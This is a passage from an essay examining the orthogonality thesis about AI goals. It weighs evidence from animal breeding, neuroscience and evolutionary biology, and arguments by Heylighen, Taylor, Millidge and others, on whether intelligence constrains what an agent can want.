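Breeders can change drives across a whole population. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia with silver foxes from fur farms. In each generation, his team tested how the foxes reacted to people and bred only from the tamest. The team didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Foxes in the tamest group, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70–80% by the time she wrote.

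Foxes normally fear people or attack them, so breeding tame foxes changed their motivation a great deal. It may also have changed their abilities. In a 2005 study, Brian Hare and colleagues hid food and pointed to where it was. Tame fox kits used these gestures as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from ordinary farm foxes. Nobody had bred the foxes for this skill, and Hare's team concluded that it was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression.

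The result has two plausible explanations. Breeding for tameness may have given the foxes a new ability to understand people. Or ordinary foxes may have had the ability all along but been too wary of the person to use it, much as a nervous student may fail an oral exam on a subject she knows well. Changing the drive changed the foxes' intelligence only if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, it changed how much of their intelligence the researchers could see.

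### Breeding for bigger brains

Breeders can also select for ability, or something close to it, and see whether drives change. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues did this with guppies, a small tropical fish. Because they couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, they let each pair breed at least twice, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They started with three stocks of 75 pairs, according to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and separately from the offspring of the quarter with the smallest. By the fifth generation, the two kinds of fish differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

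Large-brained female guppies did better than small-brained ones in a test of learning about numbers. Males are hard to motivate with food, so Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, put a female at the end of a maze as the reward. Large-brained males learned the route faster than small-brained ones.

In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) compared the fish in three situations and found that they also differed in temperament.

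| Situation | Fish | How large-brained fish differed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes in an unfamiliar open tank | 72 | They settled down faster and explored more, and the females were bolder |
| Half an hour in a brightly lit beaker | 118, including an unstressed comparison group | They released less of the stress hormone cortisol |
| Unfamiliar food pellets every day for a week | 48 | They were slower to start eating them |

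The team also checked how fast and how long the fish could swim, in case differences in fitness explained how they moved around the tank.

Selecting for brain size therefore also changed temperament, which counts against the idea that ability and motivation vary independently in guppies. The team had predicted this, reasoning that a fish that understands new surroundings better has less reason to panic. But temperament could also affect test scores, because a fish that stays calm in a strange tank may do better in a learning test than an equally clever fish that panics.

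The large-brained fish may not have been more intelligent. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the team's results showed that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a later experiment with 96 females from the same lines. The fish had to learn which option brought food and then relearn it each time the researchers switched the options. Brain size didn't predict which learning strategies they used.

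Even if the large-brained guppies were cleverer, their change in temperament matters less than it might seem, because the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. A bold fish and a timid fish both want food and mates, but the bold one takes more risks to get them. The guppies show that breeding can change how an animal pursues its goals along with how well it learns, but not that more intelligent fish want different things.

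### Clever rats or hungry rats?

The doubts about foxes and guppies are part of an older problem. Animals can't follow instructions, so psychologists have to make them want to take part in a test, usually by offering food. An animal may then do well because it is clever or because it is hungry.

Starting in the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats according to how many mistakes they made in a maze with food at the end. After several generations, almost all the rats in one line did better than almost all those in the other. Researchers called the lines "maze-bright" and "maze-dull", as if Tryon had bred rats for intelligence.

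In 1949, L. V. Searle published a study comparing Tryon's bright and dull lines of rats on about 30 measures, including several mazes. The dull rats did as well as or better than the bright rats on some of the tests. The lines also differed in their drives. The bright rats were keener on food, while the dull rats were at least as keen to escape from water and more afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Tryon may therefore have bred partly for hunger and for calmness around machinery.

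Searle's rats show the risk of reading too much into any link between ability and drives. If a test of ability is partly a test of motivation, breeding for high scores will change motivation, and the two will seem inseparable even if they aren't. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a change in drives could damage an animal's ability while making it try harder, so that its score stays the same.

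The psychologist Euan Macphail built a general argument about animal intelligence on this problem in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982) and later papers. Suppose a goldfish learns a task more slowly than a rat. The fish may be less intelligent, but it may also be less hungry, find the reward less attractive or have trouble seeing the signals. Macphail called such factors contextual variables. He argued that psychologists hadn't ruled them out well enough to show any difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans, whom he treated as an exception because of language. He therefore took equal intelligence among the other vertebrates as the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence refutes it.

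Psychologists can partly answer this by testing animals at several levels of hunger and with several rewards. If the goldfish is slower in every condition, hunger is unlikely to be the reason. But a sceptic can always suggest another variable, which makes Macphail's null hypothesis very hard to refute. Most researchers now assume that species differ in intelligence, and it would be odd if a chimpanzee and a goldfish were equally good at solving new problems. Macphail's argument is more persuasive for small differences, such as those between two lines of guppies.

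### Mice that can't make dopamine

Mice without dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to send signals, lose nearly all motivation. In 1995, Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter reported that mice engineered to lack it hardly move and stop eating and drinking a few weeks after birth. They can lie near food without seeking it, and they starve unless researchers give them L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine.

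Palmiter's laboratory later found evidence that these mice can still learn, even though they don't solve any problems. This weakens an objection that a critic of orthogonality could make, that the mice lose their intelligence along with their drives. The researchers gave some of the mice caffeine, which got them moving without restoring dopamine, and trained them in a T-shaped maze with food on one side. When the mice later had L-DOPA, they chose the correct side, so they must have learned it earlier. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them.

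Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, had already reached a similar conclusion from a review of the evidence and their own study of dopamine loss. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, treat liking, wanting and learning as separable parts of reward. An animal can therefore lose most of its wanting and still learn, although without wanting it doesn't use what it learns. If intelligence is skill at finding means to ends, the mice seem to keep some parts of that skill but can't use them until something makes them act.

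Like the studies of brain damage, this suggests that an agent needs some way to rank options, but not that it has to want food.

### Seven emotional systems

If drives and abilities can vary independently, species with very different abilities might share the same drives. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that mammals do. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) summarises his work with Lucy Biven, which identifies seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Seeking drives an animal to explore and helps the other systems work. For example, seeking sends a hungry mother to look for food for her young, and care rewards her for looking after them. Panic makes a young animal that has lost its mother try to find her.

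Panksepp located these systems mostly in regions deep below the neocortex. He thought that mammals differ more in the abilities of the cortex than in these older regions. On this account, a mouse, a dog and a human have much the same basic emotions but very different abilities to plan. Sarma and Hay accordingly divide human values into three parts: what we share with other mammals, what human thinking adds, and what thousands of years of culture have produced.

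Mice and humans share many basic motives, which we wouldn't expect if goals changed greatly with intelligence. This gives some support to the frequency reading among mammals. Macphail's doubts don't undermine the comparison, because he accepted that humans are more intelligent than other animals. But mammals may share the systems behind these motives because they inherited them from one ancestor, so mammal species aren't thousands of independent trials in which intelligence appeared with the same drives. The similarity is also very general, since the system that makes a rat search for food might make a person search for a proof. Sarma and Hay say they leave out the controversies and competing theories in this area.

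Sarma and Hay accept the orthogonality thesis but call it "not a free orthogonality", because an agent's goals affect which abilities it needs. A program for sorting family photographs needs computer vision and has little use for algebra. Clark's nutcracker similarly needs a good memory to find its buried seeds. So goals and abilities will often go together, but this doesn't rule out a very capable agent with a strange goal.

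### Old drives with new targets

All these experiments adjusted or redirected drives that had already evolved. None of them gave an animal an entirely new drive, such as a desire to count grains of sand, and then tested whether its abilities stayed the same. Rats have an appetite for salt because their ancestors sometimes ran short of it, and the drugs triggered that appetite. The laser triggered hunger, which mice already feel. The fostered rams wanted mates, as other rams do, and Belyaev's foxes may have shown people a friendliness that foxes normally show only to each other.

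Addiction comes closer to a new goal. Robinson and Berridge think drugs can make the brain's systems for natural rewards respond so strongly to cues that people want a drug even when they know taking it will be unpleasant. Natural selection never favoured a desire for heroin, and a person addicted to it may be very resourceful in getting it. But heroin can become a goal only because it acts on a system that evolved to make animals want food, sex and company.

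The animal experiments therefore count against the view that an intelligent animal must want what serves its fitness at the time. They leave open whether an animal's intelligence could work with a motive that did not come from its evolved drives. To test that, someone would have to create a new drive instead of adjusting an existing one.

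## Does thinking need particular values to find what is relevant?

No researcher has given an animal an entirely new drive, so the claim that an intelligent mind couldn't be driven by one has to rest on theory. Heylighen argues that any mind faces far more possibilities than it could examine, and that it needs values to pick out the ones that deserve attention. Animals got those values from evolution. On this view, an agent that cared only about paperclips would be so overwhelmed by possibilities that it couldn't make many paperclips. If he is right, intelligence limits which drives a mind can have, as the objection from animals requires.

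### From staying alive to noticing what matters

The argument starts from the fact that an animal has to keep rebuilding its own body, whereas a river does nothing to refill itself when it dries up. An animal dies if it stops taking in food and getting rid of waste, so some things help it survive and others threaten it. Heylighen thinks all value begins with this distinction. He finds a simple form of it in single cells, whose membranes let in food and keep out poisons.

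Natural selection removes animals that make bad choices, but an animal does better if something inside it rejects the bad choice first. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. Selectors sometimes fail, since some poisonous fruit tastes sweet, so evolution kept adding new ones. The later ones tend to reject bad choices further in advance. Pain makes you pull your hand out of a thorny bush, and the thought of pain stops you from putting it in. If Damasio's somatic markers work as he thinks, they are selectors too.

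Selectors also affect what an animal notices. Heylighen thinks vision concentrates on dangers and opportunities and largely ignores everything else. Similarly, a bat uses echoes to distinguish insects to chase, obstacles to avoid and empty space. Heylighen calls values "relevance filters" and concludes that knowledge and values can't be separated because they evolved together.

An agent without such filters would face what Heylighen calls the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. The term originally referred to a narrower puzzle about how to state, in logic, everything that an action leaves unchanged. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Everyday tasks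 have even more possibilities. Someone writing a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000<sup>500</sup> = 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers to choose from. No computer could ever compare them all.

### Filters for odd goals

As with Damasio's markers, no one disputes that a thinker needs some quick way to narrow the options, but it's doubtful that it therefore needs the filters evolution gave us.

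Heylighen's own definitions make that step harder. He defines values as "systematic preferences", which even a paperclip maximiser has. He also describes hill-climbing as about the only search method that works for every kind of problem. A walker in fog can reach the top of a hill by feeling which way the ground rises and stepping that way, occasionally backing out of a dead end. He points out that this requires some estimate of whether each step leads in the right direction. But the method works for any goal, just as the walker could use it to climb any hill.

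Game-playing programs show how such an estimate can come from learning. Programs have become better than any human at chess and Go through trial and error, as Ma and Narayanan (2026) note in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. Such a program can learn a value function, which estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. If there were 30 options at each move, a program searching six moves ahead would have to follow 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, sequences. If it followed only the three options with the best estimates at each move, it would have to follow 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729.

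This method doesn't require a sensible target. In losing chess, a variant of the game, you win by getting rid of all your pieces. Animals didn't evolve to want to lose or capture a queen, but a program rewarded for winning this variant would learn to rate positions by how quickly it could lose its queen, and its search would shrink just as much.

Heylighen's example of the 500-word answer has a similar solution. A language model chooses one word at a time, so it makes 500 choices among 10,000 words, or 5 million comparisons, instead of 10<sup>2000</sup>. Heylighen says the model picks plausible continuations, and he thinks it absorbs human values as it learns what is plausible. But a model can do much of this filtering just by learning which words usually come next. A model trained only on shipping forecasts would narrow its choices in the same way, and few of us would say that it had learned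 human ethics.

Heylighen could answer that games are too easy a test, because they have fixed rules and a clear result. A paperclip maximiser would have to deal with an open world, and he lists possible obstacles, including hurricanes, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and concrete rot. The solutions also interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but allows rust. He concludes that no agent, however intelligent, could carry out a plan to remove every obstacle.

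That is true, but no factory manager has completed such a list, and factories still make paperclips. Managers learn which hazards matter from experience, colleagues and insurance companies. People can also learn new filters for goals that evolution never gave them. An airport screener learns to see a knife in a jumble of grey shapes, and after a few months she may notice one without searching.

The manager and the screener show that evolved filters are useful for goals far from fitness, though they can't prove that a mind without evolved values would cope, because both have evolved minds. Fire, fraud and a shortage of steel matter to someone who wants only paperclips, and they would also matter to a parent who worked at the factory. An engineer might therefore copy many human filters into a machine and change only the machine's final goal.

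The frame problem could still count against the version of the orthogonality thesis that says building an agent with an unusual goal is no harder than the goal itself requires. Evolution spent billions of years on animals' filters for what is relevant, and an engineer building an agent with an unusual goal might have to replace some of them. Whether this would add difficulty beyond what the goal requires depends on how many filters goals share, which Heylighen does not estimate. The version that says only that such agents are possible would be in doubt only if no filter could work for some goals, such as making paperclips. That is unlikely for any goal towards which an agent can measure its progress, because the agent can learn a value function.

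### One goal or many

Heylighen's second objection to the paperclip maximiser is that nothing with a single overriding goal could be flexible enough to be very intelligent. Animals have many selectors that respond to different things and often conflict. A hungry animal may approach food, hear a twig crack and run, because fear has taken over. People eat without restraint when very hungry and remember their diets when less hungry. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency makes us adaptable, because each concern keeps the others from going to extremes.

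But an agent can have many local alarms and still have only one final goal. Traditional chess programs gave points for safe kings, active rooks and well-placed pawns. These often favored different moves, but the programs played only to win. Similarly, an emergency doctor responds to dozens of warning signs while trying to keep one patient alive.

Even so, a local rule can become detached from the goal it was supposed to serve. A machine that learns to collect steel because steel usually leads to paperclips might go on collecting it after it had more than it could use. If every capable mind had to depend on thousands of such rules, and the rules tended to turn into goals of their own, a pure paperclip maximiser would be much harder to build than its simple goal suggests. That would be a serious problem for the cost reading. Heylighen doesn't show that such rules must turn into goals, though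 humans, with their many competing wants, are some evidence that they do in minds that evolved.

### Motivation without a living body

Ma and Narayanan agree with Heylighen that intelligence needs more than calculation. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, makes predictions, understands causes and learns from experience. Motivation requires the agent to rank states of the world as better or worse. They argue that this ranking can't come from manipulating symbols and has to be "grounded" in something outside them. A paperclip machine's ranking would be grounded if it depended on how many paperclips there really were.

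They deny that the agent has to be alive. They don't think we can infer what intelligence requires from the fact that all existing intelligent agents are organisms with bodies to maintain. They describe survival as "a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a world that keeps changing, and think that animals needed intelligence because the goal was difficult. On their view, a similarly difficult goal in a complex enough digital environment could take the place of survival.

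They imagine a language model that works on the internet and can write its own tools. A cooperative person sets it arbitrary goals and follows its instructions, but contributes no ideas. If asked to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline, the model might sell code fixes and small programs, compare what each brings in, and do more of whatever pays best.

This only illustrates their claim, since it assumes that the agent would succeed. Heylighen could also say that a language model has already learned its filters from people. Ma and Narayanan grant that machine intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, and that a body may be the only practical way to learn how physical objects behave. That could make minds without bodies harder to build, but it has little bearing on minds with odd goals, since a robot with a body could still want only paperclips.

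Their emphasis on difficulty does suggest a link between goals and intelligence. A machine rewarded only for keeping a lamp lit would have little reason to learn chemistry or economics. If minds become intelligent by pursuing their goals, easily satisfied goals should be rarer among the most intelligent minds, contrary to the frequency reading. This doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, because there are always more paperclips to make.

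### Goals that don't fit in a mind

A mind can't have a goal that it can't represent. A honeybee can seek nectar, but it can't want a fair trial, because it has no idea of a court. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point as part of her case against orthogonality in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). One reader objected that people often have goals they can't achieve. Taylor replied that she meant limits on the values a mind can have, not on the goals it can achieve. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of social animals, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about its beauty the way mathematicians do. The reader accepted the distinction.

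This weakens the frequency reading, because the range of goals a mind can have grows with its intelligence. It also rules out some combinations entirely, but these pair simple minds with complicated goals, exceptions Bostrom had already allowed for. The objection from animals needs to rule out a very capable mind with a crude goal, but a mind that can understand a fair trial can surely understand a paperclip.

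Greater intelligence won't let an agent pursue every possible goal. Any agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so its model of the world has to leave things out, and some goals would require more detail than it could ever hold. Armstrong excluded such goals from the orthogonality thesis from the start.

The reading of the thesis as a claim about difficulty also holds up, because Yudkowsky rules out only difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal", and Taylor herself counts a goal's complexity as part of its tractability.

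She then restates the cost reading in terms of code length. Let *K* stand for the length of the shortest program that does a job. The reading then implies that

*K*(agent) ≈ *K*(intelligence) + *K*(goal) + a constant.

Taylor thinks this is wrong because a goal can reuse parts of the mind that has it. Suppose a program for a certain level of intelligence takes 1,000 pages and a full account of mathematical beauty takes 50, but the program already contains 40 of those 50. An agent that loves mathematical beauty then takes about 1,010 pages instead of 1,050. Some goals fit some minds more naturally than others. If shorter programs are more likely to arise, minds should have goals that fit them more often, which counts against the frequency reading.

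It is less clear that this refutes the cost reading. The lover of mathematics takes fewer pages than the formula predicts, but no other agent takes more. If a definition of paperclips takes five pages, all of them new, the paperclip maximiser takes 1,005 pages, as the formula predicts. Yudkowsky's wording rules out only extra difficulty, so a shorter specification doesn't contradict it.

### Obliqueness

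Taylor argues more broadly that values change as intelligence grows, but that minds don't all end up with the same values. She calls goals "orthogonal" if they don't depend on intelligence and, following the philosopher Nick Land, "diagonal" if they converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks neither description fits real minds. She also rejects the compromise that a mind's beliefs converge while its values are separate and don't change, and says that many of a mind's parts are "oblique", or somewhere in between.

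One of Taylor's arguments is that values change with intelligence, because intelligent agents tend to get rid of inconsistent preferences. Suppose you prefer an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, and will pay a penny each time you trade for a fruit you prefer. After three trades, you will have the fruit you started with and three pennies fewer. Simple agents tend to keep some preferences like these because they can't check all their preferences against each other. Taylor doubts that an agent with badly inconsistent values could be extremely intelligent.

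This is a good argument against the frequency reading, and it may rule out a few strange goals on the possibility reading. But it doesn't favour one consistent goal over another, because a paperclip maximiser is as hard to exploit as a machine that maximises staples or human happiness.

A second argument starts from the fact that someone's choices don't reveal their beliefs and values separately. Suppose Ann and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella.

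| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Value of having an umbrella in the rain | 6 | 3 |
| Value of having an umbrella on a dry day | 4 | 4 |
| Value of having no umbrella in the rain | 0 | 0 |
| Value of having no umbrella on a dry day | 6 | 6 |
| Expected value of taking the umbrella | 4⅔ | 3½ |
| Expected value of leaving it | 4 | 3 |

Ben puts the odds of rain at twice what Ann does, but he cares half as much about everything that happens in the rain. Both take the umbrella, and they would agree about any other choice if their odds and values differed in the same way. Taylor argues that if we can move part of an agent's values into its beliefs without changing what it does, and beliefs change with intelligence, then values probably do too.

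She considers this weaker than her argument about consistency, and it does seem weak. An observer may be unable to tell Ann from Ben, but an engineer who built a machine with separate files for probabilities and goals would know which was which.

Taylor's third argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Programs bet on the statements in a kind of market, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so the market can end up at almost any probability for them. In that respect they resemble values, on which equally intelligent agents can disagree forever. But the probabilities shift as the algorithm runs, because they have to fit with everything else it has worked out. Taylor sees no way to divide the algorithm into a part that changes with thought and a part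 that doesn't.

One reader replied that if the best way to pursue a goal depends on such a statement, the difficulty belongs to the goal, so the cost reading already covers it. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Taylor's doubt about whether real minds contain a separate component we could call the goal.

### When the world turns out to be different

People and animals understand what they want in terms of their own picture of the world. When that picture changes, they have to work out what their old goals now mean. For example, someone who wants to please the god of thunder has to reinterpret that goal once she understands electricity. Taylor says that human values took shape before anyone knew physics, and that learning physics can leave people unsure whether free will or morality is real. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating old goals into a new picture, and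 says she would drop the argument if someone found one.

Paperclips could cause the same trouble. They are an obvious category to an office worker but may be an awkward one for a mind that sees the world as fields and particles. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* adds that such a mind would have to keep translating between physics and "paperclip", which would use resources. The essay grants that the amount is negligible on a human scale, since people know what paperclips are well enough to order them.

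This argument is the greatest threat to the cost reading, because the extra work seems to come from the agent's growing intelligence as well as from its goal. Defenders can reply that a machine could start with an advanced picture of physics and a definition of paperclips written in those terms, so it would have no old goal to translate. But if engineers can only produce intelligent machines by letting them learn, the goal may have to survive several changes in the machine's picture of the world, and few goals might do so intact. Even then, Taylor's argument implies that goals will drift, not that they will drift towards food, safety and offspring.

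Human minds seem to work roughly as she describes. People's values change when they argue and reflect, and it is often hard to say whether someone values kindness for its own sake or because it makes life easier. Still, at least some of what animals want can change without a change in what they know, since rats given a sudden need for salt used what they already knew about the lever.

Taylor guesses "very intuitively and roughly" that intelligence and values are about three degrees from fully diagonal, but she isn't sure what question this answers. One reader put the angle at 60 degrees. Without a way to measure the angle, we can't use the obliqueness thesis to predict how much an agent's values will change. The same reader argued that at least the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis still holds, because an agent of any intelligence could reach any coherent goal that was framed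 in realistic terms. Taylor told another reader that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible.

### The price of switching goals

A short program can still be too slow to be useful, so code length doesn't settle how much computation an intelligent agent would need. Beren Millidge discusses this problem in *orthogonality is expensive*. The simplest design for a flexible agent has three separate parts: a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the result of each plan, and a reward function that ranks the results. Giving the agent a new goal would only require replacing the reward function.

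But planning every step from scratch takes a huge amount of computing. Engineers often train a system to learn directly which actions lead to reward, so that it does the computing in advance and then acts almost by habit. This is much faster, but what the system learns is tied to its reward. A program that had mastered ordinary chess in this way would be terrible at losing chess, because it would protect its queen. Some systems go further and learn only those facts about the world that affect their reward, so if the reward later changes, they can't recover what they ignored.

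Millidge's original post of March 2023 presented this as a problem for orthogonality in general. A revised version separates "orthogonality in design", which means that engineers could build an agent for any goal, from "orthogonality at runtime", which means that a single agent could switch between arbitrary goals while running. Only the second requires a lot of computation. The original post made this distinction in a footnote, and Millidge moved it into the main text after a reader complained that it was central. With that change, the argument no longer counts against the possibility and cost readings of the thesis.

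The facts that Heylighen begins with may have another explanation. Animals' broad goals have stayed the same for hundreds of millions of years, so a lineage would waste energy if it kept information for goals it would never have. We should therefore expect a bat's hearing to pick out insects and obstacles even if intelligence could serve any goal. A machine built to make paperclips, under the same pressure to save energy, would come to pick out the sounds that help it find wire.

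## Does the pairing of intelligence and drives in nature show a constraint or a contingency?

As with the bat's hearing, the pairing of intelligence and drives as a whole may reflect a constraint, or it may be a contingency that lasts because natural selection keeps removing other pairings. Biologists have argued over a similar question about bodies for decades, and their debate helps show what kind of evidence could decide between the two.

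### Gaps in the chart of life

In 1985, John Maynard Smith and colleagues gave what became the standard definition of a developmental constraint, which Amundson quotes in *Two Concepts of Constraint*. Put simply, such a constraint is a bias or limit on the variety of organisms that can arise, caused by the way they develop. For example, no mammal has six legs, perhaps because mammal embryos have no way of making a third pair.

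A limit of this kind is hard to tell apart from the effects of selection. In 1982, the biologist Pere Alberch asked readers to imagine plotting every known animal form as a dot on a chart, with a body measurement along each axis. The dots would fall into clumps with empty space between them. Selection might have killed off the forms in the gaps, or embryos might be unable to develop into them.

Alberch proposed a thought experiment to test whether selection or development made the gaps between clumps. A researcher takes the animals in one clump and breeds them for many generations with random mating and no competition, using chemicals to cause as many mutations as possible. She also records the embryos that die. If selection made the gaps, the descendants should spread across the chart. If development did, most should land in the old clumps, with a few small new clumps of animals that could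 never have survived in the wild. Alberch thought the second result more likely.

According to Wagner (2011), researchers in the 1980s screened thousands of mutant flies and found only a few kinds of variation in the number, direction and type of body segments. Some embryos lacked several neighbouring segments, and others lacked every second one. Competition between adult flies can't explain why there were so few kinds, because the limits were already visible in the embryos.

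On a chart of intelligence against distance from fitness-serving goals, every known intelligent species sits close to the fitness-serving edge, and the region where a paperclip maximiser would go is empty. The objection from animals depends on the assumption that nothing could ever occupy that region.

Even a developmental constraint in animals wouldn't show that intelligence requires drives. Mammals can't grow six legs, but insects do. Similarly, if a vertebrate brain couldn't develop without hunger and fear, a mind that developed in another way might still manage without them. To count against the orthogonality thesis, the constraint would have to apply to every possible mind, which is a much stronger claim than biologists usually make about constraints.

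Amundson distinguishes two uses of the word "constraint". People who study adaptation use it for whatever stops an animal from doing as well as it might. For example, a bird may keep choosing poor food because it can't tell it from rich food. Developmental biologists use it for limits on which forms can arise, whether or not those forms would be useful. The difference affects what we can learn from a form's absence. If a form would be very useful and has never appeared, selection can't be the reason, so we should suspect a constraint. But a crow that cared only about collecting blue pebbles would probably leave few descendants, so selection alone would account for its absence.

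### Would the coupling evolve again?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that much of the history of life could have gone differently. In a passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* reproduces, he imagines rewinding the tape of life to an ancient sea, erasing everything since and letting it run again. He asks what we could say about the predictability of "self-conscious intelligence" if the result were quite different but just as sensible. He thought nothing like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* quotes his view that living things are "basically fortuitous" survivors from a much larger set that could have worked equally well.

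Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris (2010), argues in *Evolution* that evolution has "surprisingly few choices" and that something very like a human was inevitable. His main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution. He finds it at every level from proteins to the minds of crows.

In one test, Richard Lenski has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all started from the same strain, evolving in identical conditions. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, report that after more than 65,000 generations, only one population had evolved the ability to grow on citrate, a chemical in its flask, when oxygen was present. The researchers reran the experiment from earlier stages and found that the ability depended on particular mutations that had happened beforehand. This seems to give Gould's view some support.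 Conway Morris replies that most other microbes can use citrate, and that *E. coli* in the wild can pick up the ability from loops of DNA called plasmids. He accepts that the bacteria's history mattered in the flask but considers it of "only parochial relevance".

Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution repeats itself surprisingly often in closely related lineages and less often in distant ones. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a kind of lemur, both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, but woodpeckers use their beaks, while aye-ayes, being primates, have to use their teeth and fingers.

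In both cases, though, the animal is looking for grubs. Gould and Conway Morris disagreed about which ways of life animals would evolve if life began again, but neither thought that animals could live without meeting basic needs. A replayed world might have no crows or humans, but any intelligent animals in it would still eat, avoid injury and reproduce. In that sense, the link between intelligence and drives is highly predictable.

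The pairing of intelligence and drives can be predictable and still be a contingency in the sense that matters here. Blount and colleagues cite the philosopher John Beatty, for whom a contingent outcome is one that depends on a history that did not have to happen. Every replay of evolution in Gould's thought experiment includes natural selection. A mind that engineers design need not have that history, so it might lack the pairing even if the pairing would appear in a million replays.

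### What an idle brain costs

Natural selection would remove most other pairings of intelligence and drives because intelligence takes a lot of energy. An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20–25% of its resting energy, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The brain uses 3–4% of resting energy in most mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes. In humans, the share is roughly 87% in newborns and 44% in five-year-olds.

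An animal can't reduce its brain's energy use when food is scarce. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that the brain goes on using its usual amount during starvation, and that interrupting the supply generally does lasting damage. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that each neuron uses about the same amount of energy whatever the species, so if ability depends on the number of neurons, greater ability requires more food.

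A very clever crow that wanted only blue pebbles would realise that it must stay alive to collect them, so it would eat and hide from hawks like any other crow. But it would have little reason to court a mate or spend weeks feeding chicks. Its survival would also be less secure than a normal crow's, because it would have to work out that it should eat, while other crows simply feel hungry. Its large brain would use a lot of energy, and it would leave few or no descendants.

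A much smaller disadvantage would remove such birds. Suppose two kinds of crow are equally common, and one leaves 1% fewer surviving offspring in each generation because its intelligence doesn't help it to reproduce. After 1,000 generations, there will be about one of that kind for every 23,000 of the other (a ratio of 0.99<sup>1000</sup>). Crows could go through 1,000 generations in several thousand years, a very short time in evolution. The lineage could also escape the loss by evolving a smaller brain or more ordinary wants, but either way we would never see a species of clever pebble collectors.

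Some direct evidence suggests that brains shrink when their benefits no longer justify the energy they use. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, became isolated on a Mediterranean island with fewer predators and more competition for food. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* reports that its brain shrank to half the size of those of similar animals with the same body mass. Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis*, explain smaller brains in rodents at high elevations partly by the energy that brain tissue uses. Other features that use a lot of energy can also be lost. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* cites growing evidence that selection can actively favour the loss of eyes in cave fish and of flight in birds, which biologists often attribute to gradual decay.

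Selection can also change brain size quickly. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the guppies Kotrschal's team bred for large or small brains differed by 9% in relative brain size after two generations.

Not every case fits. Foxes on California's Channel Islands are smaller than their mainland relatives but have larger brains for their size. *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* concludes that the effect of island life differs from species to species. When researchers moved wild guppies to streams with fewer predators, the fish evolved larger brains. *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases* notes that earlier comparisons had suggested the opposite.

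Biologists also disagree about what animals give up to support large brains. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* describes a comparison of 100 mammal species in which those with larger brains had less fat but did not have smaller guts. However, *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015) notes that among guppies bred for brain size, those with larger brains did have smaller guts.

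These results make it hard to predict which brains will shrink, and they should make us wary of simple explanations for any one species. But they count against the filter argument only if the larger brains did nothing for reproduction, and no one has shown that. A brain can help an animal leave descendants in many ways besides escaping predators.

### How far should the coupling change our minds?

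Suppose every airline makes its pilots pass an eye test, and a survey finds that all airline pilots have good eyesight. We can't learn from the survey whether short-sighted people can fly, because the result would be the same either way.

Bayes' theorem lets us put numbers on this. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds we gave the first explanation before the observation by this ratio gives the odds we should give it afterwards.

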